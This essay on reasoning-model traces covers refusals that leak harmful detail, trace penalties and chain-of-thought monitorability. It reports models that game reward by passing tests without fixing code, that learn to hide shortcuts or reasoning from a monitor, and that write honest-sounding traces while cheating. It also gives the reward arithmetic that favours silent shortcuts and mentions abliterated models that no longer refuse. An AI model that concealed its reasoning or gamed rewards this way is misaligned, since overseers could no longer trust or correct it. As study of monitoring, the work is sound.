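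Leaks still occur in models with ordinary safety training. *TRACE* (2026), a test set that labels traces and answers separately, includes a case in which Qwen3-8B set out detailed ways to evade a drug test and then refused to help. In one of the leaks in *Chain of Risk*, GLM-Z1-9B considered several practical aspects of a poisoning before it declined and suggested a crisis line.

### The case for holding the trace to the same standard

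A harmful procedure is as useful to an attacker in the trace as in the answer. Anyone can read an open-weight model's trace by running the model on their own hardware or using a service such as OpenRouter. Li, Hou and colleagues add that companies store traces in logs and pass them to other tools, so even a trace that no user sees may spread further than the developer intended.

This argument is strongest for hosted open models, whose users can read the trace but can't change the model. Someone who has the weights doesn't need to rely on harmful content appearing in the trace, because they can alter the model so that it no longer refuses. *TRACE* also tested versions of its models altered in this way, called "abliterated" models, and the abliterated Qwen3-8B gave the evasion methods in its final response too. Removing harmful content from the original model's traces would do little to stop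 a person who can download such a version.

Harmful reasoning also matters even if nobody reads the trace. *HarmThoughts* (2026), which labels harmful behaviour within traces using 16 categories, points out that two models can give equally safe answers after very different reasoning. One may have considered the request and rejected it, while the other found reasons to help but happened to produce something harmless. Training that rewards only the answer treats both the same, so the second model can keep reasoning this way and cause harm on another request.

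Developers can make traces safer without scoring them during training. Li, Hou and colleagues compute the average activations of safe and unsafe text for each of their 20 principles. As the model writes, they steer it away from the unsafe average on each principle where its activations are closer to that average than to the safe one. Across three small models, the largest reductions were 77.2% for unsafe traces and 48.1% for unsafe answers. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept 97.7% of its accuracy on general tests. Training on examples of good safety reasoning, as in deliberative alignment, also shapes the trace.

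The most direct method is to lower the reward whenever a judge finds something harmful in the trace. Several laboratories avoid doing this.

### What a penalty on the trace can teach

The best-known warning comes from OpenAI, where Baker and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Reward hacking means earning a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model may make the tests pass without fixing the program. The model they studied often wrote in its trace that it planned to do this, so a second model could catch it by reading the trace. But when they trained a model with a penalty for such thoughts, strong enough training taught it to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

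Google reported a similar result in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

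If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start had become 126 by the end. Those the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor reading the traces could still have caught most of the shortcuts, but it would have missed four times as many as before. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the thoughts, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often.

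The incentive is easy to see. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1, honest work earns p on average because it sometimes fails, and mentioning a shortcut costs c:

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | p |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 − c |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 1 |

If the penalty c is large enough, honest work gets a higher reward than a shortcut the model writes about, but a shortcut it doesn't write about still gets the highest reward. The penalty therefore changes the behaviour only if the model can't take the shortcut without writing about it.

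### How far the lesson carries over to refusals

Google's result is about shortcuts in training tasks and doesn't measure refusals. But when a request is plainly harmful, a model that gets a reward of 1 for refusing and loses c for writing a harmful sketch gets the most reward by refusing without the sketch. It gets no extra reward for harmful thoughts it keeps out of the trace, so it has no particular reason to hide them. Penalizing operational detail before a refusal might therefore be fairly safe, although no published experiment on refusals seems to have tested this directly.

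The parallel with shortcuts is closer when the sketch helps the model earn its reward. Under OpenAI's safe-completion training, for example, the model gets a higher reward for a more useful answer, and it may need to work out which details are dangerous to write one. Penalising those details in the reasoning would favour a model that works them out without writing them down. Its answer might be just as good, but a monitor would have less warning of a bad one.

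A badly designed penalty could also discourage the model from recognising harm. To refuse a disguised request, the model often has to state what the user really wants, as o1 did with the ROT13 message. A judge that can't distinguish this from helping would penalise it.

A less honest trace matters more on some tasks than on others. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that traces are often unfaithful on easy tasks, which the model could do without them, but informative on hard ones, where the model needs the written steps. Refusing a blunt request is easy, and Ri and colleagues could usually predict the outcome before the trace began, so a less honest trace would make monitoring only slightly less effective there. It would matter more when an agent plans a long series of actions, since the trace may be the only early sign of harm. The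 two cases are hard to separate in practice because the same model handles both, and if it learns to conceal its reasoning when refusing, it could also do so when planning.

Training can also shape the trace when the reward doesn't depend on it, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) warns. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 replication with open models, describes a case where training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from departing from its original predictions. The models still learned to cheat, but their traces described honest attempts to solve the problem. This is probably because the original model would have written an honest-sounding trace, so keeping that text and changing only the solution incurred the smallest penalty. Developers often use the same penalty in safety training to protect a model's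 general abilities, and they would need to check for this effect.

### Rewarding traces for being informative

Some researchers want to train the trace to reveal more instead of leaving it alone. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes rewarding traces that help predict the output. For a prompt X, a trace Z, an output O and a property Y of that output, such as whether it is harmful,

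I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The left side measures how much the trace reveals about the output. The first term on the right is the part about harm, and the second is everything else. Developers can increase the left side without labelling any output as harmful, so there is no particular judge for the model to deceive. However, the increase may come from the second term, and in the extreme case the model could copy its answer into the trace.

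*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tested this objective on three models whose traces had become less informative. One had learned to hide its reasoning from a monitor, according to Bakker and Anwar's summary (2026). Training on the objective restored most or all of what the traces had lost. In models with undamaged traces, it also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

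This makes traces more useful to a monitor but doesn't make them harmless. A trace that predicts a harmful answer well will probably contain some of the same harmful content. The method therefore suits traces that the public can't read.

### Hiding the trace and leaving it unpenalised

A company that controls access to its model can avoid much of the conflict. It can let the model reason freely, have its own monitors read the raw trace and, like OpenAI and Anthropic, show users only a summary or nothing. The graders in OpenAI's safe-completion training don't read the trace, and Google cites its accidental run to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

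*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists two legitimate reasons for withholding reasoning traces: competitors could train their own models on them, and they sometimes contain dangerous information. The second reason implies that a trace can be harmful even when the model refuses. Withholding traces addresses this by limiting who can read them.

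Users' access to reasoning traces has narrowed over time. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, a smaller model summarised only the longer traces, around 5% of all traces, and users could read the rest in full. The programmer Simon Willison found that limit frustrating. Now Anthropic's customers see a summary at most. A summary can omit a dangerous procedure or the sentence that explains a refusal, and users can't check what was left out.

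Withholding raw traces hurts researchers more than users. Nearly all the detailed evidence on when models decide to refuse comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can't cut, resample or probe a trace they can't obtain. They also can't reproduce a developer's own scores for how honest or readable its traces are. Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose on five indicators, including access for outside experts and the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss. At least one developer had reported each indicator, but none had reported all five. Davies and Bearman recommend giving raw traces to qualified third parties, who could then check them without any harmful content being published.

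The arrangement also depends on traces staying informative, which is becoming less certain. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models were poor at controlling what they write in their traces, which makes deliberate concealment harder. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was already much better at controlling its traces, but the test for this ability didn't exist when Google released the model. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control, and that better base models can do more reasoning without a trace. It predicts that traces will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

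OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which can do many more tasks without writing a trace. Google describes Gemini 4 Argon's traces as harder to monitor than those of earlier models, though still legible and informative. A model that needs its trace less may draft harmful content less often before it refuses. But if it complies, a monitor may find no sign of harm until the answer begins.
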